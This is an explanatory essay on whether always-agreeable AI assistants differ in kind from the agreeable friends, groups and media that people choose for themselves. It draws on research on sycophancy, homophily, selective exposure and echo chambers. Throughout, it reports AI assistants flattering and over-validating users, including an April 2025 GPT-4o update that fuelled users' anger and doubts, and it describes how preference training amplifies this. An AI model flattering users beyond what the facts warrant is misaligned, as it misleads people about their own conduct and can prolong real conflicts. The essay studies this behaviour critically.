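# Always-agreeable AI assistants and self-chosen agreeable company: whether they differ in kind

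## What is being compared, and what would make the difference one of kind?

People have always sought out agreement. They make friends with those who resemble them, read newspapers that share their politics, and take their troubles to whoever is most likely to side with them. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now agree with them too, often more than human advisers do. Researchers call this excess agreement sycophancy, and they disagree about whether it is a new kind of risk or more of an old one. If agreeable assistants do what agreeable friends have always done, a century of research on friends, groups and partisan media should mostly apply to them, but it may not if they do something else.

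The question now affects many people personally. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of with people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

Suppose a woman's sister arrived two hours late to their father's birthday dinner, the woman made a cutting remark in front of the guests, and the two have not spoken since. The woman wants to know who was right. She can ask a close friend who has known both sisters for years, a group chat of friends who see most things the way she does, or an AI assistant. Any of them might tell her that she was right.

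### Agreement, flattery and company

The friend and the group chat are self-chosen company, meaning the friends, partners, groups and media that a person has picked and could leave. Two habits shape such company. Homophily is the tendency to associate with people like oneself, and selective exposure is the choice of information that supports one's beliefs over information that challenges them. Neither requires anyone to want flattery. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people end up in agreeable company by accident. They choose online contacts they like, who tend to be similar to them, and then rely on those contacts to find out what is going on in the world. "Friends make for good parties, but poor information networks," he writes. The woman's group chat probably formed around a shared sense of humour rather than to judge family disputes.

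Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a person more than the facts or the merits warrant. If the sister did behave badly and the remark was fair, an assistant that sides with the woman is correct rather than sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on this distinction and counts only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. That is easy to judge when someone gets a sum wrong, but harder in a quarrel, where there is no established right answer to check against.

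A second term is therefore needed. Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of a person's actions, outlook or self-image, as opposed to agreement with a factual claim. A reply can validate a person while contradicting what they literally said. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a benchmark for this behaviour, borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the value people derive from their self-image. A reply can preserve face actively, for instance by praising the woman for standing up for her father, or by avoidance, by staying vague about the remark she made in front of the guests.

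Researchers have not agreed on what counts as sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts mostly agreed that deferring to a user's opinions and open flattery count. They split over softened feedback and a comforting tone, which are a good part of what a friend offers after a family row. The choice of definition can also reverse a model's ranking. Ye and colleagues point out that one benchmark, which tests whether a model abandons its factual answers when challenged, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model tested, while *ELEPHANT*, which scores personal advice, ranked it the least.

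"Echo chamber" is looser still. In everyday use it means a setting in which a person hears mostly views like their own, but researchers define and measure it in different ways, and *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that reviews of the field find the results inconsistent and sometimes impossible to compare. Nguyen proposes distinguishing echo chambers from epistemic bubbles, in which other voices are left out but not discredited. Members of an echo chamber have learned to regard outsiders as dishonest, malicious or unreliable, and to place unusually high trust in one another. Hearing the missing voices can burst a bubble, but hearing outsiders may make an echo chamber worse, since members already have a reason to dismiss them and may take their appearance as confirmation.

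The group chat is a bubble if none of its members has heard the sister's side. A phone call from the sister explaining that her car broke down might change everyone's mind. The chat becomes an echo chamber once the friends have persuaded the woman that her family always makes excuses, because she would then take the call as another excuse.

By this standard, people who call AI assistants echo chambers are mostly describing bubbles. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes the psychologist Luc LaFreniere saying that AI can become an echo chamber "just like social media". Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, quotes the researcher Shomik Jain warning of one "that you can't escape" for people who talk to a model at length and outsource their thinking to it. Neither remark involves distrust of outsiders. An assistant that hears and affirms only the woman's account creates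 a bubble by leaving out her sister's. It would create an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense only if the conversation also lowered the woman's trust in her sister, her friends or anyone else who might disagree.

Philosophers also dispute whether such settings are bad in themselves. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022) argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem for knowledge and that people in them should try to get out. Jennifer Lackey, whom the paper argues against, holds that the structure is neutral and that the content circulating inside it is what matters. If Lackey is right, harm has to be measured separately from how much agreement a person hears.

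### How an assistant becomes agreeable

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on example conversations. Many then add preference training, in which people compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. The developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that scores any reply by how much people would probably like it, and they adjust the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters tend to like agreement, replies that agree with the user score well. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined a published set of such choices and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though the preference model built from them also rewarded truthfulness.

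A small bias can grow in the process. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work with an idealised version of preference training in which

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β stands for how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model at first sides with the woman in half its replies, and that the replies taking her side score one point higher than the rest. At β = 1 it will side with her 73% of the time, and at β = 2, 88%. The bias has to be there to begin with, however. When Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions containing a user's mistake, agreeing replies outscored corrections on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those, selecting harder for reward made sycophancy more common. On the others it made sycophancy rarer.

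In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

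Newer work suggests that human raters contribute less to sycophancy than this account implies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three large sets of human choices, often strongest where agreement was appropriate anyway. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three small open models through every stage of training. After training on example conversations, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models wrote many of the example conversations and had been through preference training themselves, so human ratings may have had an indirect effect. The standard account probably describes one of several real mechanisms. Which stage caused the sycophancy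 makes little difference to the woman with the quarrel, since nobody at any stage was trying to please her in particular.

### Added risk

Suppose the assistant takes her side and the rift with her sister drags on. How much of that is the assistant's doing depends on what she would have done otherwise. Added risk is the harm that follows from an AI conversation minus the harm that would have followed from whatever it replaced.

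The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harm is the chance that the sisters are still not speaking a month later, and that this chance is 40% after a conversation with an assistant that takes her side.

| What the AI conversation replaces | Chance of a lasting rift without the AI | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| An honest friend who knows both sisters | 25% | +15 points |
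| A loyal friend who always takes her side | 40% | 0 |
| An anonymous forum where strangers vote on who was wrong | 30% | +10 points |
| Nobody | 45% | −5 points |

The assistant's reply is the same in every row. It does real damage if the alternative is the honest friend, who would have told her to apologise for the remark, but makes no difference if the alternative is the loyal friend. The forum is blunt, but she may dismiss what strangers say. In the last row she is left alone. She might brood, in which case even a flattering conversation could calm her down, or she might cool off, in which case the assistant has prolonged the quarrel.

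This makes much of the evidence harder to interpret than it looks. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared people who received sycophantic replies with people who received replies that disapproved of what they had done. That comparison isolates the effect of sycophancy very well, but it estimates added risk only for the top row, where the alternative is someone willing to say she was wrong. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, came closer to the full subtraction. Their participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups. On that outcome the added risk was about nil, whichever alternative one subtracts. But a donation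 is very different from a family quarrel, and people may be easier to sway when their own conduct is in question.

Nobody seems to know which row is most common, but researchers do have evidence about people's inclinations. After a week of advice conversations, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which people who talked to a sycophantic assistant ended up nearly as inclined to seek advice from AI as from close friends and family. But people can be comfortable asking a chatbot without dropping a friend. The woman may well ask both, in which case the proper comparison is between the friend alone and the friend plus the assistant.

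### Three tests for a difference of kind

Added risk measures how much harm the assistant does, but not whether the harm is of a new kind. The phrase "different in kind" is vague enough that two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it applies. The three tests below tie the phrase to things that somebody could find out, though they are not an established instrument from the research literature.

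The source test is whether the same message has a different effect when it comes from an AI instead of a person. The woman could receive the text "you had every right to say it" under her friend's name or from the assistant. If she hardens against her sister equally in both cases, the source has no effect of its own, and any remaining difference must lie in which messages assistants send and how often.

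An assistant passes the range test if it reaches a level of agreement or availability that human company never reaches. A higher average is not enough. Human company includes doting parents, courtiers and the loyal friend in the table, so an assistant that agrees more than most friends but no more than these is still within the human range. It might still pass on availability, because even the most devoted friend has to sleep.

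The missing-check test is whether the assistant entirely lacks some correction that all human company contains. The loyal friend may never contradict the woman, but may still get bored of the subject by the third week, or run into the sister and hear about the car. Both are corrections of a sort, though unintended. The test is not met if any human company lacks the check, or if the assistant supplies even a faint version of it.

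An assistant that passes one of the three tests is not necessarily more dangerous than a bad friend. Even if it fails all three, and so differs from agreeable company only in degree, it can do a great deal of harm if it reaches enough people.

### The two cases in brief

Someone who thinks the difference is only one of degree can point to what the assistant and the group chat have in common in the quarrel. Both hear one side of the story, and the woman likes being told she was right, whoever tells her. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists features that human and AI sycophancy share, namely disproportionate agreement, uncritical validation and the suppression of dissent. It also cites studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people even when they could see it was insincere. The desire for agreeable company is also older than chatbots. *Technological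 folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces chatbot sycophancy partly to the biases of the people who rate the replies, including homophily, the preference for people like oneself. On this view, preference training is an indirect way of choosing an agreeable friend, except that strangers make the choice. The resulting assistant takes less effort and is easier to reach than a loyal friend, but these are differences of degree.

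The case that always-agreeable assistants are something new begins with their combination of a partisan newspaper's agreement and a friend's ability to answer. A friend also has a temper, a reputation and a place in the user's life, so one who calls the user's sister a monster may later have to sit across from her at a wedding. Dohnány and colleagues, who supply material for both sides, argue that companionship sets chatbots apart from social media and partisan news. They also argue that chatbots differ from human partners because they give way too readily when challenged and may not push back when someone crosses a line. A user who dislikes the chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. Du and colleagues add that flattery between people happens within roles and shared histories, is often mutual, and frequently has an audience that may find it ridiculous.

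A sceptic will answer that plenty of human company also lacks some of these limits. A pen friend abroad will never meet the sister, and a paid flatterer doesn't want to push back. Defenders of the "something new" view can accept both examples but reply that the pen friend may still lose patience and the flatterer still expects to be paid, whereas the assistant has none of these limits.

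## How much agreement do people already arrange for themselves?

Most people who open an AI assistant already have a good deal of agreement in their lives, and the assistant's agreement either adds to it or replaces it. Researchers have tried to measure this existing agreement since the 1950s, psychologists mostly by watching what people choose to read and sociologists by comparing friends with one another. Both find that people lean towards agreement, though less than the popular image of people sealed inside bubbles suggests. People also tend to overestimate the agreement in their own circles.

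### The taste for agreeable information

In 1957 the social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed an explanation of why people prefer to hear agreement. According to his theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their beliefs or actions conflict with one another. Once they have committed themselves to a view or a decision, they relieve the discomfort by collecting support for it and neglecting whatever counts against it. The theory probably applies to the woman who fell out with her sister. She presumably thinks of herself as a decent person, but she has just embarrassed somebody at a family dinner. On Festinger's account she will look for a way to reconcile the two, and her friends' opinion that the sister deserved it gives her one.

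Early experiments seemed to support Festinger's theory. In one from 1961, mothers said whether they thought a child's development depended mainly on genes or environment, then chose between speeches defending each position. They overwhelmingly chose the speech they already agreed with. But in 1965 the psychologists Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 reports of such research and found little support for the theory. When people had a free choice, the results contradicted it about as often as they confirmed it. Outside the laboratory, people did mostly come across material they agreed with, but perhaps only because they were surrounded by it. Freedman and Sears called this de facto selective exposure. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* lists some of the causes they had in mind, such as education, occupation and social connections. For example, a farmer who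 buys a farming paper for the grain prices also gets political views he is likely to share, whether or not he is looking for agreement.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, tried to settle the argument with a meta-analysis, statistically combining the results of 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant decided something, such as whether a store should extend its manager's contract, and then chose further reading from a list of titles, half supporting the decision and half contradicting it. Hart and colleagues excluded studies that did not offer both kinds because, they argue, without a choice nobody can tell whether people are avoiding disagreement or are just uninterested. For example, Nixon voters who paid little attention to anti-Nixon news may have paid little attention to news in general.

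On average the participants preferred agreeable information by d = 0.36. The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations, so the gap in appeal between agreeable and challenging material was a little over a third of the ordinary spread in people's responses. Odds are easier to picture. Hart and colleagues convert between the two with

d = ln(odds ratio) / 1.81,

which makes 0.36 equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.92. In a straight choice between one agreeable article and one challenging article, people would pick the agreeable one about 66 times in 100. Dolores Albarracín, one of the study's authors, told the Illinois News Bureau it was "good news" that people seek out the other side about one time in three.

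An average like this probably doesn't describe any particular person, because the results varied greatly with the circumstances. The table lists some of the averages that Hart and colleagues found, and the last column shows the result of applying the formula above to each.

| Circumstances | d | Agreeable choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66 |
| Political topics | 0.46 | 70 |
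| Topic tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 72 |
| Topic not tied to the person's values | 0.24 | 61 |
| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 78 |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 55 |
| Low-quality material on offer | 0.00 | 50 |
| Agreeable material more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73 |
| Challenging material more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33 |

Hart and colleagues explain the pattern by two motives, defending a view and getting things right. The first is usually stronger. People who felt strongly committed to a position looked for more support, as did people who lacked confidence in it, which makes sense if they were seeking agreement as protection. But the preference reversed when the other side's material was obviously useful. For instance, participants who expected to debate an issue often wanted to read their opponents' arguments beforehand. The reversal rests on only 11 of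 the 300 groups in the analysis, but the gap between useful and useless material was among the largest Hart and colleagues found.

Whether the woman wants to hear her sister's side may therefore depend on what she plans to do next. If she only wants to stop feeling bad about the remark, she will ask the group chat, but her sister's version becomes useful if the two have to sit together at a wedding on Saturday.

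Reassurance from a friend or an assistant probably doesn't make people more open to criticism of their views. Across all the studies, participants who had just received support for their view showed a weaker preference for further support (d = 0.16) than those who had received neither support nor challenge (d = 0.38), but this difference disappeared in the studies that varied support directly.

These experiments are also old, with half the results dating from 1981 or earlier, and university students made up 84% of the groups. The few groups that included other adults showed a stronger preference for agreement, so the average may somewhat understate the preference in the general population.

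### What people actually read and hear

Experiments can show that people prefer agreeable news without showing how much of it they read in daily life. The participants usually saw equal numbers of agreeable and challenging titles, and could tell which was which. Real news comes in other proportions, and people read it for reasons other than agreement, such as checking the football results.

Researchers tracked the online news reading of 727 people and found that they were more likely to open a story that supported their opinions and only slightly less likely to open one that challenged those opinions. Both effects were modest. Once readers had opened a story, the researchers saw no sign that they gave up on it because it contained views they disagreed with. An experiment that makes people choose between two articles cannot distinguish seeking agreement from avoiding disagreement, because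 anyone who picks the agreeable article also passes over the other. Someone who likes agreement but doesn't much mind disagreement will read both kinds of story, but more of the kind they agree with.

Social media may do less to surround people with like-minded company than its reputation suggests. *Partisanship Meets Social Networks* (Baldassarri and de Jong, 2025) describes an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people who left Facebook came to think less well of other ethnic groups, probably because their online contacts had been more mixed than the close friends and relatives they spent the time with instead.

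Some studies have found echo chambers on social media, but others have not. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 129 studies and traced much of the conflict to differences in what researchers measured. Studies based on homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, often find echo chambers, as do studies that apply computational methods to platform data. Studies of the content people see across all their media, including surveys, tend not to.

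Two researchers can disagree about whether the same person is in an echo chamber and both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a man follows 200 accounts, of which 180 share his politics. A researcher who maps his network will place him in an echo chamber. A researcher who asks about everything he heard in a week will also count the evening news, the radio at work and his brother-in-law's opinions, and may well place him outside one. A review of nearly 500 articles on digital media and democracy, summarised by Hartmann and colleagues, likewise found that social media broadened the news people saw and also helped like-minded groups to form.

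Records from a platform cover only what people did there, while surveys cover the whole day but depend on memory and honesty. An earlier review of 55 studies found that studies using platform records clearly showed echo chambers and that those using people's own reports did not. Some of that gap could come from people who like to think they read widely. The Hartmann review may also lean slightly towards finding echo chambers, since its search left out the terms "selective exposure" and "content exposure", which would have returned more than 10,000 results. On balance, the evidence suggests that most people get a fairly mixed range of information overall, even where their contacts on one platform are not mixed.

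Hartmann and colleagues add that researchers have barely studied instant messaging. That is unfortunate here, because a group chat like the woman's might be where people agree with each other most, and nobody outside the chat can see it.

### How friends come to be alike

A reader can drop a newspaper without consequences, but friends have to choose each other. Friends also bring opinions on everything, not just the subject that brought them together, so if people select friends for agreement, the effect could be much broader than that of choosing agreeable reading.

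The social psychologists Angela Bahns and Chris Crandall, with collaborators, studied 1,523 pairs of people who were already spending time together, drawn from 11 samples. They compared the two members of each pair on personality, attitudes, values, recreation, and alcohol and drug use. The two members were more alike than chance would predict on 86% of the variables.

That number is the share of variables on which the researchers could detect any similarity, so a weak resemblance counts as much as a strong one. *Birds of a Feather Do Flock Together* (2017) reports correlations between friends' personalities of 0.12 to 0.31, based on behaviour rather than questionnaires and on more than 46,000 people. Squaring these correlations shows that one friend's score accounts for roughly 1% to 10% of the variation in the other's. Friends are reliably alike, but usually not very alike on any one trait.

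Friends might be alike because they chose each other for their similarity or because they grew alike afterwards. If they grew alike, old and close friends should be more similar than new ones. But in the 11 samples, similarity did not rise with the length of the friendship, its closeness, or how much the pair had discussed the attitude. It rose a little with intimacy, and more reliably when the attitude mattered to both friends. Two further studies followed students who met in large lecture classes. The pairs as a whole were no more alike than expected by chance, but the 23% who kept in touch after the first meeting were. The researchers concluded that friends are alike mostly because people choose early on to keep seeing those who are similar to them.

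The students in the lecture class filled in the survey some time after they met, so those who stayed in touch could have become more alike in the meantime. This weakens the evidence slightly, but across all the samples, selection still looks like the better explanation of why friends are similar. Whether agreeable company changes people in other ways, such as by making them more extreme or more certain, is a separate question.

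If people do select their friends, having more candidates should let them be more selective. Bahns, Crandall and Kate Pickett compared 268 students at the University of Kansas, which had more than 25,000 students, and at four small colleges in the same state. According to Scientific American's *A Friend Like Me*, friends at the large university were more alike in their attitudes, values and behaviour than friends at the small colleges, even though a bigger, more varied campus might be expected to produce more varied friendships.

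However, students rated their friendships as less close at the university (5.2 out of 7) than at the small colleges (5.9), although the pairs had known each other for similar lengths of time. Bahns attributes the difference to how easily students thought they could find new friends. At a college of 500 people, a student who falls out with a friend will see that friend in the cafeteria the next day and has few possible replacements. This gives the student a reason to tolerate differences and put effort into the friendship.

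This result is suggestive, but its base is rather narrow. The large-campus data come from one university, and the campuses differed in more than size. Time's *Friends Like Me* notes that the small colleges had more Black students, and that friends of different races often resembled each other in other ways, such as values. PsyPost's *Friends tend to be somewhat closer if their demographic characteristics are similar* describes work by Markus Jokela that found a positive link between demographic similarity and closeness, so similar friends are not less close as a general rule. The campus study supports the claim that choice makes friends more alike more strongly than it supports the claim that similarity makes them less close.

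### Agreement that is partly imagined

People seem to care more about feeling similar than about being similar. Dolan (2025), in *Similarity in long‑term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*, reports on a review of nearly 340 studies of couples, which found that people value the feeling that a partner is like them, while actual similarity matters less than most people assume. Felt and actual similarity can differ because people are poor judges of what those close to them think.

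*Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks* (Goel, Mason and Watts, 2010) measured the gap between how much friends agree and how much they think they agree. The study used a Facebook application, launched in 2008, that asked people yes-or-no questions about their own politics and then asked how their friends would answer. The questions included whether a friend would pay higher taxes for universal health care and whether a friend sympathised more with the Israelis than with the Palestinians. Many of the friends had answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare the guesses with the friends' own answers. They had 12,163 complete comparisons, involving 900 people.

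Friends agreed 75% of the time and thought they agreed 80% of the time. Random pairs from the same sample agreed 63% of the time, so friendship added only about 12 points. But the sample was young and heavily liberal, and many questions had an obvious majority answer, which raises agreement between any two people. Goel and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate agreement on a question that split the sample exactly in half. The first three rows below show those estimates. The last two show the results for someone whose view is shared by 40% or 60% of the sample.

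| Friends | Actually agree | Think they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances who don't discuss politics | 62% | 75% |
| Typical friends | 67% | 78% |
| Close friends who discuss politics | 73% | 80% |
| Friends of someone with a minority view | 58% | 70% |
| Friends of someone with a majority view | 75% | 84% |

People often fail to notice when their friends disagree with them. Friends recognised about 90% of their agreements but only 41% of their disagreements. Even close friends who talked about politics noticed only 46% of their disagreements. If two typical friends answered 100 evenly divisive questions, they would agree on 67 and recognise about 60 of those agreements, but they would also mistake about 19 of their 33 disagreements for agreement. By this rough arithmetic, they would be wrong about a quarter of the agreement they think they share.

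People overestimate how much their friends agree with them partly through projection, assuming that a friend thinks as they do, and partly through stereotyping, guessing from the sort of person the friend is. The minority in the table helps to separate the two. If people only projected, a conservative among liberals would expect as much agreement as the liberals do. If they only stereotyped, their guesses would not lean towards their own view. People with minority views expected less agreement than others, but still more than they had, so they seem to do both. Conversation helped surprisingly little, as people were no better at spotting disagreement about war and taxes than about whether a friend would rather fly or read minds. Some participants were unsettled to discover that they did not know what their own husband or wife thought.

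A friend who disagrees may also be keeping quiet. In *It could turn ugly*, Cowan and Baldassarri (2018) asked a large and varied sample of American adults when they reveal their political views and when they withhold them. People shared more with friends and family than with co-workers. To avoid conflict, they also withheld their views specifically from people they disagreed with. If everyone does this, each person hears mainly from those who agree and may come to think that nobody around them disagrees. Cowan and Baldassarri conclude that such company only appears to share the same views.

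Goel and colleagues doubted that avoidance could explain their results, because friends would have to notice a disagreement before they could avoid it. But only one of them has to notice it. If the woman complains about her sister at every opportunity, a friend who thinks she is being unfair can change the subject and leave her believing that they agree. Friends probably filter the news they pass on too. PsyPost's *Scientists identify a psychological phenomenon that could be reinforcing political echo chambers* describes work by the psychologist Pierce Ekstrom on "selective communication", the tendency to be choosy about which political information one shares.

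Baldassarri and de Jong surveyed Americans during the 2022 congressional elections, when tension between the parties was high. Of their respondents, 41% named at least one supporter of the other party among the people they discussed important matters with. Among these close contacts, supporters of the respondent's own party outnumbered supporters of the other party almost four to one. Acquaintances were more mixed. On average, about 33% were from the other party, and only 5% of respondents had no acquaintances from it.

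Respondents were reporting other people's politics, so the true mixture may be greater still. Someone who projects their own views onto others, or whose neighbour is being tactful, will count an opponent as an ally. The survey also shows that disagreement comes mostly from acquaintances. In a pilot study, these were mainly neighbours, colleagues, and people met while shopping, exercising or at church, whom nobody picks for their opinions. The company people choose most freely is also the most agreeable, and much of the correction in ordinary life comes from people who happen to be there.

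Someone who already believes that friends agree with them 78% of the time may not notice much change on switching to an assistant that nearly always agrees. But the assistant states its agreement, whereas much of the agreement people attribute to friends was never expressed or never existed. Friends' hidden disagreement can still come out if they are asked directly or lose patience.

### From more choice to an adjustable assistant

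Other studies, like the Kansas one, link having more choice to having more similar friends. In-Mind's *To affinity and beyond!*, a psychology magazine article, describes a comparison of Japanese and American participants. Both groups preferred friends like themselves, but the Americans' friends were actually more similar to them. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared Japanese and American participants who saw equal opportunities to make new friends and leave old ones. Another Japanese study found that close friends were more alike if they knew more people overall. The American Sociological Association's *Study Shows Why Cliques Thrive in Some Schools More Than in Others* (2014) reports that high schools offering more choice, for example through more elective courses, have more cliques and more segregation.

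People even arrange for agreement in what they read. Hart and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable information grew with the number of items on offer. In one experiment they reviewed, participants choosing from two pieces of information slightly favoured the challenging one (d = −0.29), those choosing from four clearly favoured the agreeable side (d = 0.65), and those choosing from ten favoured it more strongly (d = 0.85). Hart and colleagues suggest that a long list may overload people, who then rely on what they already think.

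An adjustable assistant could be an extreme case of this trend. A student at a large university can choose among thousands of possible friends, but each has fixed opinions and can take offence. An assistant's user can ask again or switch to another assistant, and has nobody to make up with afterwards. If similarity keeps rising as choice grows and leaving gets easier, users will end up with more agreement than any friendship provides, for the same reason that Kansas students had more like-minded friends than students at small colleges did. That would be a difference of degree, unless the agreement went so far beyond what human company provides that the assistant passed the range test.

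The extrapolation assumes that choice causes the similarity. Most of the evidence compares people or places that also differ in other ways, and none of it covers more choice than a big campus offers. The extrapolation also assumes that users want agreement enough to seek it out. Choosing agreement two times in three is a moderate preference, and it reverses when criticism is useful, as it often is to someone checking a business plan. Data on which style of assistant people pick when they have the option would be a better guide.

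A harder problem is that similarity and agreement are different things. The campus study measured whether friends held the same attitudes, and nearly all the other evidence on friends is about politics or personality. None of it shows how often a friend says "you were right" after a quarrel. Two sisters-in-law who vote the same way can disagree about a birthday dinner. When a like-minded friend does take the woman's side, it is usually because the friend sees the matter the same way. That limits how much the friend will agree with, whereas an assistant that gives way under pressure has no such limit. The campus study also found that easily replaced friends were less close. If the same is true of assistants, their users would get a great deal of agreement from company they cared little about, and might give it little weight.

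Finally, the extrapolation assumes that the user does the choosing. In the experiments that Hart and colleagues collected, the challenging article was always on the list, and people could choose it when they needed it. A person who asks an assistant about a quarrel normally sees one reply. If the model is sycophantic by default, that reply will favor her side whether or not she sought support. Freedman and Sears's farmer, who wanted the paper's grain prices and got agreeable views along with them, is then a closer match for her than the student on the large campus.

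## Does agreeable company change what people believe and do?

Agreement does no harm if it doesn't change what people believe or do. A farmer who buys a newspaper for the grain prices may have shared its politics before he subscribed. Thirty years of reading it may not have strengthened his views, or each week's editorial may have strengthened them slightly. Researchers need to know which of these happens before they can estimate how much risk an agreeable assistant adds.

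### Selection, influence and shared surroundings

In *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) used a 2021 survey of British adults to compare people whose friends agree with them politically and people whose friends don't. They measured affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Among Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative, the gap was more than 20 points wider than among Conservatives with an even mixture of friends. Labour supporters showed the same pattern.

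Twenty points is a lot, but the friends may not have caused it. People who loathe the other party may choose friends who loathe it too, and as Hobolt and colleagues point out, supporters of the other party may not want to be friends with them. Shared surroundings could also be the cause, for example if everyone in a town blames the same government for closing a factory. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who both then put on weight. Anyone who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that one had picked up bad habits from the other.

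*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question parents ask: "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Suppose Ian would jump if his friend Joey did. Joey may have inspired him. Or the two may have met through a shared love of jumping off bridges, or on a roller-coaster because both are thrill-seekers. They may also both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying. Ian's parents need to know which explanation is right, because restraining Joey will help keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey influences him.

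Shalizi and Thomas show that observing which friend jumps first usually can't establish whether one influenced the other. Suppose thrill-seeking affects both whom people befriend and what they do, and researchers haven't measured it. If Joey jumped yesterday, he is more likely to be a thrill-seeker. Since friends tend to share the trait, his friend Ian is also more likely to be one, and so more likely to jump today. Joey's behaviour yesterday therefore predicts Ian's today even if Ian never heard about it. Adjusting for measured traits removes the problem only if they capture everything relevant. One study of instant-messaging users adjusted for 46 characteristics, but could still have missed a relevant one.

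The last section's evidence suggested that friends are alike mostly because they chose each other. But people who already agree could still make one another more extreme or more certain. The cleanest way to test this is an experiment in which researchers, not participants, decide who hears what.

### Taking agreement out of the feed

The largest such experiment took place on Facebook around the 2020 US presidential election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured whose posts American users saw. The median user got 50.4% of their posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About one in five users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

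The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and, for a randomly chosen half, moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed for three months. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what that half saw in their feeds, compared with 53.7% for the other half. On a typical day, they saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. Researchers from Meta, Facebook's owner, worked on the study, but the company had no power to block the results.

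Nyhan and colleagues looked for changes in eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and found none. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 55th. The result held for liberals and conservatives, for people with extreme views, and for people who had started with a lot of like-minded content. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant.

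This is strong evidence that like-minded feeds are not a major cause of political hostility. It is weaker evidence that agreement has no effect, because the experiment removed less agreement than it appears to. The researchers classified posts by the politics of the source, so a conservative friend's holiday photographs counted as like-minded content for a conservative. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political. If the same was true of the 51 posts that disappeared each day, only three or four were about politics. Participants also still had television, their families and everyone else they talked to.

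Removing agreement may also fail to undo its earlier effects. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they acknowledge that increasing it might have had a larger effect. A newer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives that concern some support. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to either a chronological feed or X's algorithmic feed, which promoted conservative content. After seven weeks, 25.2% of those who had switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who had stayed with the chronological feed. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the switch moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

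Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the conservative activists they had begun following while using it. A study that only switched the algorithm off would have suggested that it had no effect. The experiment shows that exposure can continue after its original source is removed. But it doesn't show that this happens with agreement in particular, because X's algorithm promoted conservative posts whether or not the reader was conservative. Switching the algorithm on or off didn't affect how people felt about the two parties.

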